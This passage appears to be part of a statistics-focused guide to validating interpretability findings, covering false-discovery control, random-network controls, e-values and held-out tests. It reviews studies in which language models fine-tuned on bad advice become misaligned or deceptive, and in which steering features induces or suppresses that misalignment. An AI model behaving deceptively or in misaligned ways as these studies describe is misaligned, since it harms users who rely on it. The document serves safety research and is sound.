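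Researchers can test whether general damage explains a result by building controls that are meant to damage the model. Kadir and Sonntag blocked image attention in whole layers, in random sets of 200 and 400 heads, and in heads that attend mostly to text or to the first token. None of these controls scored above 0.025 on necessity, while the discovered set scored 0.125, so general damage doesn't explain its result. For generated text, Luo and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is both unsafe and coherent.

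### Estimating the false discovery rate from controls

Random controls can also give a rough estimate of the FDR for a whole list:

estimated FDR = (share of controls that pass × number of candidates tested) / number of candidates that pass

Suppose the researcher tests 100 features and finds that intervening on 30 of them lowers deception by at least 10 points. Of 200 matched random features, eight (4%) do the same. If all 100 of her features were null, she would expect about four to pass, so the estimated FDR is 4/30, or about 13%. This estimate errs on the high side because it treats all 100 features as null, when some are presumably real. The calculation also requires the number of controls that pass, which can't be read from a band of typical random effects like the one Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot.

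Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) report the necessary counts in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They wanted to split a steering vector for a broad property, such as "unsafe", into more specific concepts, such as hacking, explosives and manipulation. They took the activations on texts with the broad property, subtracted the most similar activations on texts without it, and trained a 16-feature dictionary on the differences. Language models then described the effect of steering with each feature. The researchers kept the features that were relevant to the dataset, had the described effect on new instructions, and did not duplicate one another.

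Across eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, 36 of the 128 features survived. Hiramatsu and colleagues then replaced the features with 128 randomly chosen differences from the training data, and 13 of these survived. The estimated false discovery rate is 13/36, or 36%. Because so few controls survived, chance alone could move this estimate to between about 20% and 60%.

But these random picks are not true nulls, because each is the difference between a text with the property and one without it, and so probably contains some of the concept that the dictionary was meant to find. Some of the 13 may be good steering directions, in which case 36% is too high. The comparison was meant to test whether the dictionary produces more usable directions than picking differences at random, and it shows that it does. Better controls for estimating the FDR would be differences between pairs of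 texts that both lack the property, put through the same filter.

The filter's rule against duplicates also complicates the estimate. Whether a candidate passes depends on the others in its group, so fewer candidates could pass from a group of good but similar directions than from a group of varied ones.

### Randomising the whole network

A researcher can also keep the search method and randomise the model. A brain scan of a dead salmon, reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), inspired this control. The researchers showed the salmon 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Of 8,064 small volumes of tissue, 16 appeared to respond to the photographs at p < 0.001. Chance alone would produce about eight, and neighbouring volumes tend to pass the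 threshold together. After correction for multiple tests, none passed, even with the error rate set at 25%.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar demonstration on BERT, an older language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

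Correcting for multiple tests removed the salmon's false positives, but it would not remove the probe's success on new sentences. A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so its activations carry information about which words a review contains. Those activations can therefore have a real association with sentiment even though the network has learned nothing.

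To account for this, Méloux and colleagues compare the trained model with 20 randomly initialised copies, using the same rank p-value. With 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. On identifying parts of speech, the middle layers did do significantly better. In a third test, on the locations of places, the last layers of Pythia-160M also beat networks that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere. So the control can reject some findings without rejecting all of them. However, its p-values have the same minimum of 0.048, so 20 random networks are too few to correct for testing all of BERT's layers.

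Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers contained features that looked interpretable. A researcher who finds 200 features associated with deceptive prompts could train a sparse autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model and repeat the search. If she finds 150 such features there too, most of her original list may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than anything the model learned.

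This control can show that a finding depends on training, but not that the trained model uses the feature. It also can't replace matched random features in a steering test, because a random network produces gibberish and has no deception to increase or reduce. Méloux and colleagues themselves call removing such artefacts "a very low bar". They see it as a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well. For example, if either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour, one search may find the first and another the second, and both findings would pass a comparison with random networks.

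## Causal tests that can stop at any time

Testing a feature's causal effect by ablating it on 1,000 prompts takes 1,000 extra model runs, and testing 100 matched controls on the same prompts takes 100,000 more. An ordinary p-value becomes invalid if a researcher watches the results arrive and stops once they look convincing, which is tempting when a test needs this many runs.

Suppose that ablating a feature has no effect on deception. A researcher computes a two-sided p-value after every 50 prompts and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is 5% with one check, 14% with five, and about 25% with 20 (1,000 prompts). If she tests 100 such features with up to 20 checks each, about 25 will falsely appear to affect deception, instead of about five with a single check. In simulations from *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, repeated checking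 raised the error rate to more than twice the nominal level by 10,000 observations. If she never runs out of prompts, most standard tests are certain to give her a false positive eventually, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains.

She could fix the number of prompts in advance and look at the results only once. If she wants to be free to stop at any time, she needs a different measure of evidence.

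### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the final wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of finishing with 20 or more is at most 1/20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. A large gain is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

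An e-process is the gambler's running wealth over a series of bets. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, provided that the decision to stop uses only results already seen. Ville's inequality then says that, under the null hypothesis,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Constant checking is safe because the inequality holds across all the checks together. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) relies on the same inequality for auditors who choose new test cases based on earlier results.

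To test one feature, the researcher runs the model twice on each prompt, once unchanged and once with the feature ablated, and scores each answer for deception from 0 to 1. Let x_t be the unchanged score minus the ablated score on prompt t. It lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if ablation reduced deception. The null hypothesis is that x_t is zero or negative on average, so that the feature is not necessary for deception in the sense that removing it would reduce deception. Before each pair of runs she chooses a stake λ_t between 0 and 1, and afterwards she multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ_t x_t:

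E_t = (1 + λ_1 x_1) × (1 + λ_2 x_2) × … × (1 + λ_t x_t)

Under the null hypothesis, each factor averages at most 1, whatever happened on earlier prompts, so the product also averages at most 1. The researcher can base each stake on earlier results but not on the result she is about to see.

Suppose every score is 0 or 1 and she always stakes 0.5. Her wealth grows by half when ablation turns a deceptive answer into an honest one, halves when it does the reverse, and stays the same when the answer doesn't change. After 100 prompts, ablation has removed deception on 20 and introduced it on five, so her wealth is 1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁵, or about 104. At that rate of growth, she would typically have passed 20 after about 65 prompts and could have stopped there with an error rate of 5%.

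She can test more demanding hypotheses by changing x_t slightly. If she subtracts 0.05 from x_t and keeps her stakes below 0.95, she tests whether ablation reduces deception by more than five percentage points. To compare the feature with matched random controls, she can draw a new control for each prompt and let x_t be the score with the control ablated minus the score with the target ablated. This tests whether ablating the target reduces deception more than ablating a control does on average. Many random features would also beat the average, so she would still need to rank the target against individual controls to show that it is unusual.

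### The e-BH procedure

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. With m candidate features and a target false discovery rate (FDR) of q, the adapted procedure, e-BH, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kq), then selects the k features with the largest e-values. The table gives the cutoff at q = 0.05 and roughly how many prompts are needed to reach it if ablation removes deception on 20% of prompts and introduces it on 5%.

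| Candidates | Features selected | E-value each must reach | Prompts per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 65 |
| 89 | 6 | 297 | 123 |
| 89 | 1 | 1,780 | 161 |
| 2.1 million | 500 | 84,000 | 244 |
| 2.1 million | 1 | 42 million | 378 |

Wealth grows exponentially when the effect is real, so reaching a cutoff of 42 million takes only about six times as many prompts as reaching a cutoff of 20. The number of features is a bigger problem than the cutoff. Running 378 prompts on each of 2.1 million features would take about 800 million ablated runs, compared with about 11,000 to run 123 prompts on each of 89 candidates.

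The proof that e-BH controls the FDR starts from its selection threshold. If the procedure selects k features, each has an e-value e of at least m/(kq), so 1/k is at most qe/m. Every false discovery adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion (FDP), so the FDP is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all null features. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most m of them, so the FDR is at most q. Expected values add up whether or not the features are related, so the bound also holds for near-duplicates and features that rarely fire together.

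The proof uses only the fact that each selected e-value is at least m/(kq). It therefore also covers a list that the researcher has trimmed by hand, as long as every remaining feature meets the cutoff for the shorter list. Suppose she has selected 500 of 2.1 million features and wants to keep only the 20 whose labels mention lying. She keeps her guarantee at q = 0.05 if each of the 20 has an e-value of at least 2.1 million, whereas she would lose it if she had used p-values.

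This flexibility reduces power. In the example with 20 favourable changes and five unfavourable ones, the e-value of 104 counts in e-BH as a p-value of 1/104, or 0.0096. A sign test planned for exactly 100 prompts would give a one-sided p-value of 0.002. Converting ordinary p-values into e-values usually loses even more power. Wang and Ramdas give one valid conversion, 1/√p − 1, which reaches 42 million only if p is below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

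*Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) refines e-BH to recover some of this power without weakening the guarantee. Suppose two candidates have e-values of 35 and 10, and q is 0.05. E-BH selects neither, because it requires one value of at least 40 or two of at least 20. The refined procedure selects the first, because both 35 and the average of the two values, 22.5, are above 20.

### Stopping when there are many features

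An e-value can fall as well as rise, so more data can remove a feature from the list. The researcher may stop testing each feature at a different time and freeze its e-value there, but she can't go back and use the highest value each one reached. Ville's inequality allows using the maximum for a single feature, but *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) constructs a case in which doing so for a list raises the FDR to about 1.08 times the target. The paper also gives formulas that shrink past maxima enough to make them safe to use, but under the milder of its two examples, a feature would need a maximum of about 32,000 to count as having an e-value of 297.

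The decision to stop must also not use information about future results. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show how this requirement can fail when several tests share data. Suppose features A and B are near-duplicates, and a researcher runs A through all her prompts before starting B. She can predict from A's results where B's wealth will peak, and stop B there. She can avoid this problem by testing all the features on one prompt before moving to the next, with each prompt drawn independently of the earlier ones.

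### Six features in GPT-2 small

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML workshop, 2026) applies e-BH to dictionary features. Khera built an e-process for each feature from paired runs with and without ablation. On a synthetic task with known answers, the average FDP over ten random seeds was zero at a target of 0.05, and the procedure found features with large effects more readily than those with small ones. The zero FDP is encouraging but weak evidence about the error rate, because a procedure that made a false discovery in one run out of 20 would still have a 60% chance of ten clean runs. The proof for e-BH is a better reason to expect FDR control, provided the e-values are valid.

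Khera then tested 89 candidates in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the same kind of sentence completion that Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied. In their example, "John gave a drink to" should be completed with "Mary". The procedure selected six features at q = 0.05, so each had an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. The ablation results are stronger evidence than these interpretations, which describe only when a feature fires.

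If the choice of the 89 candidates depended on the test prompts, m should be the number of features in the original pool, as with p-values. For a dictionary of 24,576 features, such as the one Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched, the cutoff for six selections would be about 82,000.

Knockoffs with normally distributed copies selected nothing on the same data. This isn't clear evidence that e-BH is better, because knockoff+ can't select fewer than 1/q features, which is 20 at q = 0.05. If only six of the 89 candidates add information about the answer, it must therefore select nothing in at least 93% of runs. At q = 0.1 it would have to select nothing in at least 75% of runs, and at q = 0.2 the minimum of five features would not force it to select nothing.

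Khera's abstract gives a level of 0.05 for e-BH and no separate level for the knockoffs. If both used 0.05, the knockoffs' minimum list size could explain the whole difference between their results, unless 20 or more of the candidates add information. Knockoffs can return a long list when many features carry some signal, as they did for Enkhbayar. If 20 or more candidates do add information, the difference would more likely come from the low power of knockoffs on overlapping features and the poor fit of a normal distribution to sparse activations.

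The two methods also test different null hypotheses. Knockoffs test whether a feature's activation adds information beyond what the other features provide, while Khera's test measures the effect of removing the feature. A more informative comparison would run knockoffs at q = 0.2 as well, or use Fischer and Sechidis's version, which converts the knockoff statistics into e-values so that the researcher can raise q if no features are selected.

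### Estimating the size of an effect

E-BH selects features but does not estimate the size of their effects. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the same kind of bet to estimate an effect while the experiment is running. The researcher first defines the quantity to be estimated, which must be the average of a bounded score over stated distributions of prompts and of interventions.

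The result can depend heavily on the distribution of interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped activations from other images into both the original and the pruned network and measured how often the two agreed. With the best pruning method, they agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%.

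Asiaee reports the estimate as a confidence sequence, an interval updated after every run. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any of them. The researcher can construct the sequence with a betting method from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), running a separate bet against every possible value of the average and dropping a value once the bet against it reaches 20. A simpler construction, based on Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the number of runs and the range of the score, but betting gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little.

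For the indirect-object task, Asiaee took circuits of three to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, gave the model a corrupted prompt, and restored those heads' activations from the clean prompt. On average, this recovered 96–97% of the lost behaviour. After 2,000 runs, the Hoeffding interval was the estimate plus or minus 0.070, while the betting interval was plus or minus 0.005. Establishing that the 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% took 1,875 runs with Hoeffding and 102 with betting. Across the experiments, betting generally required 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

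That saving is relative to a loose method that also allows constant checking. A test with a planned sample size can need fewer runs than either. For example, Asiaee's betting method needed 64 runs to establish at least 90% agreement between the original network and an identical copy, while a planned one-sided binomial test needs 29 if all of them agree. The betting method needs more because it caps the stakes at 0.5, so each agreement multiplies the wealth by at most 1.05. Higher stakes could match the 29 runs, but a single disagreement would then reduce the wealth to zero.

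Asiaee also tested the guarantee in 500 simulated experiments, checking the interval after every ten runs and stopping as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true average 96.6% of the time.

The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures, without changing the quantity she is estimating. Suppose one type of intervention makes up 10% of the stated distribution. She draws 70% of her tests from that distribution and devotes the other 30% to the suspicious type, which then makes up 37% of all tests. To recover the original average, she weights every result from the suspicious type by 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, and every other result by 1/0.7, or 1.43.

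In Asiaee's trials, adaptive sampling, which is guided by past failures, did not reduce the number of runs needed. Showing that agreement was below 70% took a median of 118 runs with adaptive sampling and 88 with ordinary sampling. Showing that agreement was at least 90% in a borderline case took 3,800 runs with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with ordinary sampling. There were only five trials of each, and the results varied widely, but they give no reason to use adaptive sampling to save computation. It may still be useful for collecting examples of failure.

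### Where these tests fall short

The bets require a bounded score, but many measures of a model's behaviour have no bounds. The usual measure on the indirect-object task is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names, which can be any number. Asiaee converts it to a share of behaviour recovered and clips that share to between 0 and 1. Clipping is reasonable for showing that a circuit recovers at least 90%, but a test of necessity, which looks for any effect at all, has to keep the negative values. If an intervention recovers 50% on half the prompts and makes things worse by 50% on the rest, the true average is zero, but the clipped average is 25%.

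Redundancy is a more basic problem. If either of two features is enough to produce deception, ablating only one changes nothing, so that feature's e-value stays at 1 no matter how many prompts the researcher uses. The result correctly indicates that neither feature is necessary on its own, but she would be wrong to discard both.

GPT-2 small has a known case of this on the indirect-object task. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name, and researchers have identified eight backup heads that can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 other heads by the effect of ablating each one. The chance that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup was 60%, where 50% would be no better than guessing. Ranking the heads by how much their effects grew after the three main heads were removed raised that chance to 94%.

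After a search like Khera's, a researcher could use this idea by keeping the six selected features ablated and testing the remaining 83 again on new prompts. Testing every pair of the 89 features would take 3,916 tests, and testing every pair of 2.1 million features would take about 2.2 trillion. The second round would still miss a redundant pair if neither feature passed the first round.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) instead attributes some of this compensation to heads that already counteract the main heads in the unmodified model. Ablating a main head also reduces that counteraction, which can look like the model repairing itself. The size of this response depends on how far the ablation moves the activation, so setting a component to zero can give a different result from setting it to its average.

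For dictionary features, the researcher also has to choose between erasing everything along the feature's direction and subtracting only the feature's own contribution. Erasing also removes what overlapping features write along that direction, so it can make a feature look necessary when one of those other features is responsible. The experiments in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) switched from erasing to subtracting. An e-value is evidence only about the kind of ablation used in the test.

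Khera and Asiaee tested their methods on synthetic data, a digit classifier and GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Researchers have used necessity tests with ordinary corrections more widely. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined 3.9 million features in six models, ablated those that fire on a single vocabulary item, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg. The mathematics of e-values is the same for a model of any size, but larger models take more compute to test. Testing for open-ended behaviour such as deception also requires the model to write a full answer each time and a grader to score it. Effects may also be smaller than in the worked example. If ablation removes deception on 4% of prompts and introduces it on 1%, reaching an e-value of 297 takes about 610 prompts per feature instead of 123.

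## Staged searches and held-out validation

Causal tests take too much compute to run on 2.1 million features, so researchers search in stages, starting with a score that is quick to compute. If they use the same prompts at every stage, a feature that passed the first stage by luck can have a final measurement that is partly inflated by the same luck.

### The winner's curse

Suppose again that no feature in the dictionary is linked to deception. The researcher correlates each feature's activation with the "deceptive" label over 1,000 prompts and multiplies each correlation by √1,000 to get a z-score. The z-scores of unlinked features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about one feature in 740 scores above 3. Among 2.1 million features, the largest z-score is usually about 5, a correlation of about 0.16. If she had tested only that feature, its p-value would be about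 6 × 10⁻⁷. On 1,000 fresh prompts, the same feature's correlation will usually fall between −0.06 and 0.06.

The measured correlations of real targets also shrink on fresh data. If she keeps the 1,000 highest scores, a feature needs a z-score of about 3.3 to get in. A real target with a true correlation of 0.063 has an expected z-score of only 2, so it gets in about 10% of the time, when chance has raised its score. When it does, its measured correlation averages 0.12, nearly double the true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It hardly affects strong targets: one with a true correlation of 0.16 gets in 96% of the time, and when it does, its score is on average only 2% too high.

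Steering tests have the same problem. If 1,000 features have no effect on deception and each measured change has a standard error of four percentage points, the largest apparent change will be about 13 points.

### What fresh data makes possible

Once the researcher has fixed her shortlist, a null feature on it has the same chance of passing a test on fresh prompts as any other null feature, because luck on the old prompts doesn't carry over. She therefore has to correct only for the tests she runs on the fresh prompts, however many features she searched to make the list. For 1,000 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/1,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2,100 times the threshold for the full dictionary.

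Splitting the prompts between selecting features and testing them weakens both stages. Suppose the target feature has a true correlation of 0.2 and there are 1,000 prompts in total. Testing every feature on all the prompts, with a correction for 2.1 million tests, finds the target 77% of the time. Using 500 prompts to pick the top 1,000 features and the other 500 to test them finds it 55% of the time. If it is practical to compute a score for every feature, a single test on all the data is better. Splitting is worthwhile when the later test takes too much compute to run on the whole dictionary, as steering does, or when the researcher wants an unbiased estimate of the effect.

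A researcher can reuse the same prompts across stages that only narrow the list of features. She needs fresh prompts for the final measurement and for any p-value that she corrects only for the size of the shortlist.

### OpenAI's search for persona features

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on obviously bad advice in eight subjects and on insecure code, which gave them nine misaligned models. They then searched for features that control the misalignment.

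| Stage | Features left | Basis for keeping a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 2.1 million | |
| Activation | 1,000 | Largest average increase in activation across the nine models |
| Steering at one strength | 40 | Most misalignment when steering the original GPT-4o |
| Steering at 15 strengths | 10 | Most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent |

The search took 1,600 combinations of feature and strength, whereas steering with the whole dictionary at a single strength would have taken 2.1 million.

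The ranking, both rounds of steering and the reported misalignment scores all used the same 44 prompts. The final ten were therefore selected for high scores on the prompts used to report their results, so their reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

Other results in the paper make it unlikely that the ten features are artifacts of those 44 prompts. Wang and colleagues ranked the features again using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Eight of the ten were still in the top 1,000, where a randomly chosen feature would have a 1 in 2,100 chance of being. The four strongest, a "toxic persona" feature and three sarcasm features, were in the top 100. This confirms that the features' activation also rises on other text, but it doesn't confirm the steering effect. Wang and colleagues also tested steering on a broader set of prompts covering several kinds of misbehaviour. Steering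 with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts on these prompts, but not more factual errors.

They also steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten features, which reduced misalignment. This is partly new evidence because the 40 shortlisted features were those that raised misalignment in the original model, but the test reused the old prompts.

Averaging over nine models protects against quirks of a single fine-tuning run but not against quirks of the prompts, because all nine models answered the same ones. If runs and prompts contribute equally to the chance variation in a feature's score, using nine runs instead of one lowers the standard error by only 25%. Also using nine times as many prompts would bring the total reduction to two-thirds.

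The nine models were also trained on similar data, all of it synthetic. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written data, some gave misaligned answers, many of them borderline incoherent, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. So the consistency across the nine models may not extend to models that become misaligned in other ways.

### BLOCK-EM's separate evaluation prompts

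Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected features on the same 44 prompts but kept the final measurement separate. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy fine-tuned on bad financial advice, using a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer. They kept the 250 features whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose average fell most.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then put each of these 500 features through an induce-and-repair test. They steered the original model in the direction the feature had shifted, to see whether misalignment appeared, and steered the misaligned model in the opposite direction, to see whether it went away. They added the two effects together and kept up to 80 features. After trying a range of steering strengths on each, they chose 20 and penalised them during new fine-tuning runs.

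They measured the outcome on 29 other prompts, after an automated check that none overlapped with the 44. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on financial advice raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. A penalty strength of 1,000 held it to 21% with almost no incoherent answers, and a strength of 100,000 held it to 2.8% with 12% incoherent. The 93% average reduction over six domains came from reusing these 20 features, at a strength of 13,000, when fine-tuning on other subjects such as legal advice and vulnerable code. (These results are for one pass through the training data, and misalignment returns with longer training.)

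Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, but this is a weak control because most random features would rarely move far enough to trigger the penalty. The 20 features whose activation shifted most are a better comparison because they certainly move during fine-tuning. Penalising them reduced misalignment only partly, so the steering tests improved the selection.

At high penalty strengths, misalignment was lower on the 44 prompts used for selection than on the 29 held-out prompts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu attribute this gap to selection, and the winner's curse would produce such a gap. But the two sets cover different material, and the held-out prompts may be harder, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure selection bias. Splitting all 73 prompts at random would have separated the two explanations.

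With only 29 prompts, the standard error due to the choice of prompts could be as high as 7.6 percentage points at 21% misalignment, and adding seeds or judges does not reduce it. This error makes the exact figure uncertain, but it is too small to explain a fall from 40% to 2.8%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu made some choices after the held-out results were visible. They measured every penalty strength on the 29 prompts, so the result for the strength they highlight is subject to selection bias. The bias is probably small, because strong penalties worked well across a wide range. They also built 15 alternative sets of features and ran two of them through the six-domain test. The better one cut misalignment by at least 95%, but testing it on new prompts matters more because it was the best of several attempts.

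The held-out result is evidence for the 20 features as a set, but some of them could still be false discoveries. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment dropped sharply when they increased the set from 10 features to 13, yet penalising only the three added features did little to reduce it. To find out whether one feature contributes, a researcher would have to remove it from the set and repeat the fine-tuning.

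### Replications on open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeated the search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It made the comparison stricter in one respect by pairing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, so that changes due to the domain itself would cancel out.

Of the 126 candidates chosen by label, 25 (20%) induced misalignment with at most 10% incoherent answers. The strongest feature in each model produced between 16% and 62% misaligned answers. A feature's position in the activation ranking did not correlate with its steering effect, so researchers should not treat rank within the shortlist as evidence of that effect.

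As controls, the study drew 50 random features per model from the same top 200. Their best misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20% in the three models with reported figures, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label (permutation test, p < 0.001). The comparison slightly favours the chosen features, because the study tested the promising ones at additional steering strengths, which gave them more chances to score well. But the random features stayed so close to zero that a few more attempts would hardly have closed the gap, so choosing by label was useful here.

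These controls also show that sampling noise is a minor problem for this test. An aligned model almost never gives a misaligned answer, so a null feature is unlikely to seem to induce misalignment. Repair tests start from a model that gives misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, so noise can easily produce an apparent improvement of a few percentage points.

Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four successful Llama features, and one of the five in Qwen, in an earlier search using the same dictionaries. This agreement is encouraging, but the searches were not independent because the later one prioritized the kinds of labels that had proved relevant in earlier work.

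The features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently realign misaligned models across medical, legal and security data. A researcher who plans to suppress a behaviour should therefore validate features by testing whether they suppress it.

### What to hold out besides prompts

A random split tests a feature only on prompts similar to those used to select it. In the GPT-2 search that found a "cryptographic keys" feature, the link with failure came from 45 prompts about keys. A random split would have put about half of these prompts in each set, and the feature would have passed validation. Holding out whole objects or sentence templates would have shown that the link did not generalize.

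*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that is not a transformer, and repeated 102 of its intervention measurements on a dataset from a second source. Of these, 32 concerned newline tokens, and the paper narrowed its claim about them to the first dataset.

Steering can also depend on the wording around a prompt. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's steering demonstrations on Llama 3.1 and reproduced the basic effect, but found it sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context. A held-out set should therefore include the contexts in which the researcher will use the feature, such as long conversations or system prompts that were absent from the search.

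The judge model can also introduce errors. If it grades sarcasm as malice, the search will favour features for sarcasm, and grading fresh prompts with the same judge will repeat the error. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used one judge for the search and averaged its grades with a second judge's in the final results. The second judge's grades alone would be a more independent check, because they weren't used to choose the features.

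Fine-tuning runs differ even on the same data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used three random seeds for their main result. They also repeated the search on health advice, and features from that search reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on financial advice. This is stronger evidence than another seed would provide, because the training data also changed.

The last thing to vary is the dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features reappeared across seeds at a sparsity setting of 64, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256.

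A researcher can partly predict which features would reappear in a second dictionary without training one. A ranking based on six statistics from a single training run placed a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a ranking based on how often each feature fires.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features often span a space that reappears across dictionaries, although each dictionary divides it differently.

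An unstable feature can still be a good intervention target. If steering with it reduces deception on held-out prompts, that result holds even if another dictionary lacks the feature. Stability matters more when a researcher claims that the model itself has a "toxic persona" feature, or plans to train a new dictionary and look for the same feature there. In either case, the researcher should repeat the whole search on a new dictionary and compare the directions found, or the spaces they span.

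### Stability under resampling

A researcher with no extra prompts can still check how much her shortlist depends on the particular prompts she has. She draws a new dataset of the same size from them, with replacement, repeats the search, and measures how much the two shortlists overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 features that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

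Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times per dataset when searching for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also paraphrased prompts and changed the search settings. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. This is partly because a component's causal effect varies widely between prompts, even when it is measured exactly rather than approximated with gradients.

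Two lists can overlap little even when every entry is real, for example if 300 features are about equally relevant and the researcher keeps only 100 each time. High overlap also doesn't prove that the entries are real. In the searches for visual attention heads, two halves of the data gave nearly identical lists, yet none of the sets steered the model significantly better than random ones.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned resampling into a selection rule with a guarantee. They delete each example with a set probability, repeat the search on what is left, and do this 1,000 times. In their image experiments, they deleted examples with a probability of 60% and kept a component only if they could be confident that more than 95% of such searches would select it. The decision to keep it would then stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples,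 where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the required share of searches, and p is the deletion probability. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each search then uses about 1% of the examples, so the method needs a large dataset.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. They also seemed much more accurate on images, for example scoring 94% on a set of difficult photographs, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles, so these scores don't show whether the circuits can distinguish their own class from others.

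The guarantee also covers only small edits to the dataset. A feature that follows a quirk shared by many prompts is stable under resampling. Deleting 60% of the prompts in the GPT-2 example would still leave about 18 that mention keys, and the search would probably select the keys feature again.

Resampling is no substitute for a held-out set, and dividing data between selection and evaluation involves a trade-off. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split 15 variants of its inputs between the two in different ways. Using ten variants for selection instead of three raised the overlap between selected sets from 0.39 to 0.65 but lowered the reliability of the evaluation from 0.77 to 0.68. Reliability was highest, at 0.80, with five variants for selection and ten for evaluation.

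### Predictions made in advance

A held-out set loses its value if the researcher looks at the result, adjusts her method and tries again. She can prevent this by recording her prediction, and what would count as failure, before she collects the final data.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, applied this rule to a proposed mechanism in small recurrent networks. He fixed the predictions and thresholds first and then tested them on 300 newly trained networks. At the preset threshold, 97.8% of the networks he flagged were flagged correctly, and he caught 92% of those he should have flagged. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their thresholds. Reporting the failures is useful because readers who saw only the two successes would not know how many hypotheses he had tried.

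Training 300 large language models for such a test is impractical, but fine-tuning 20 is realistic. Wang and colleagues found that the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated their misaligned models from their aligned ones. To test this, a researcher could fix the feature and the cutoff, fine-tune 20 new models on new data, and predict which are misaligned before grading their answers. If all 20 predictions were right, she could be 95% confident that the method's accuracy on such models is at least 86%.

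### Real targets lost at the first screen

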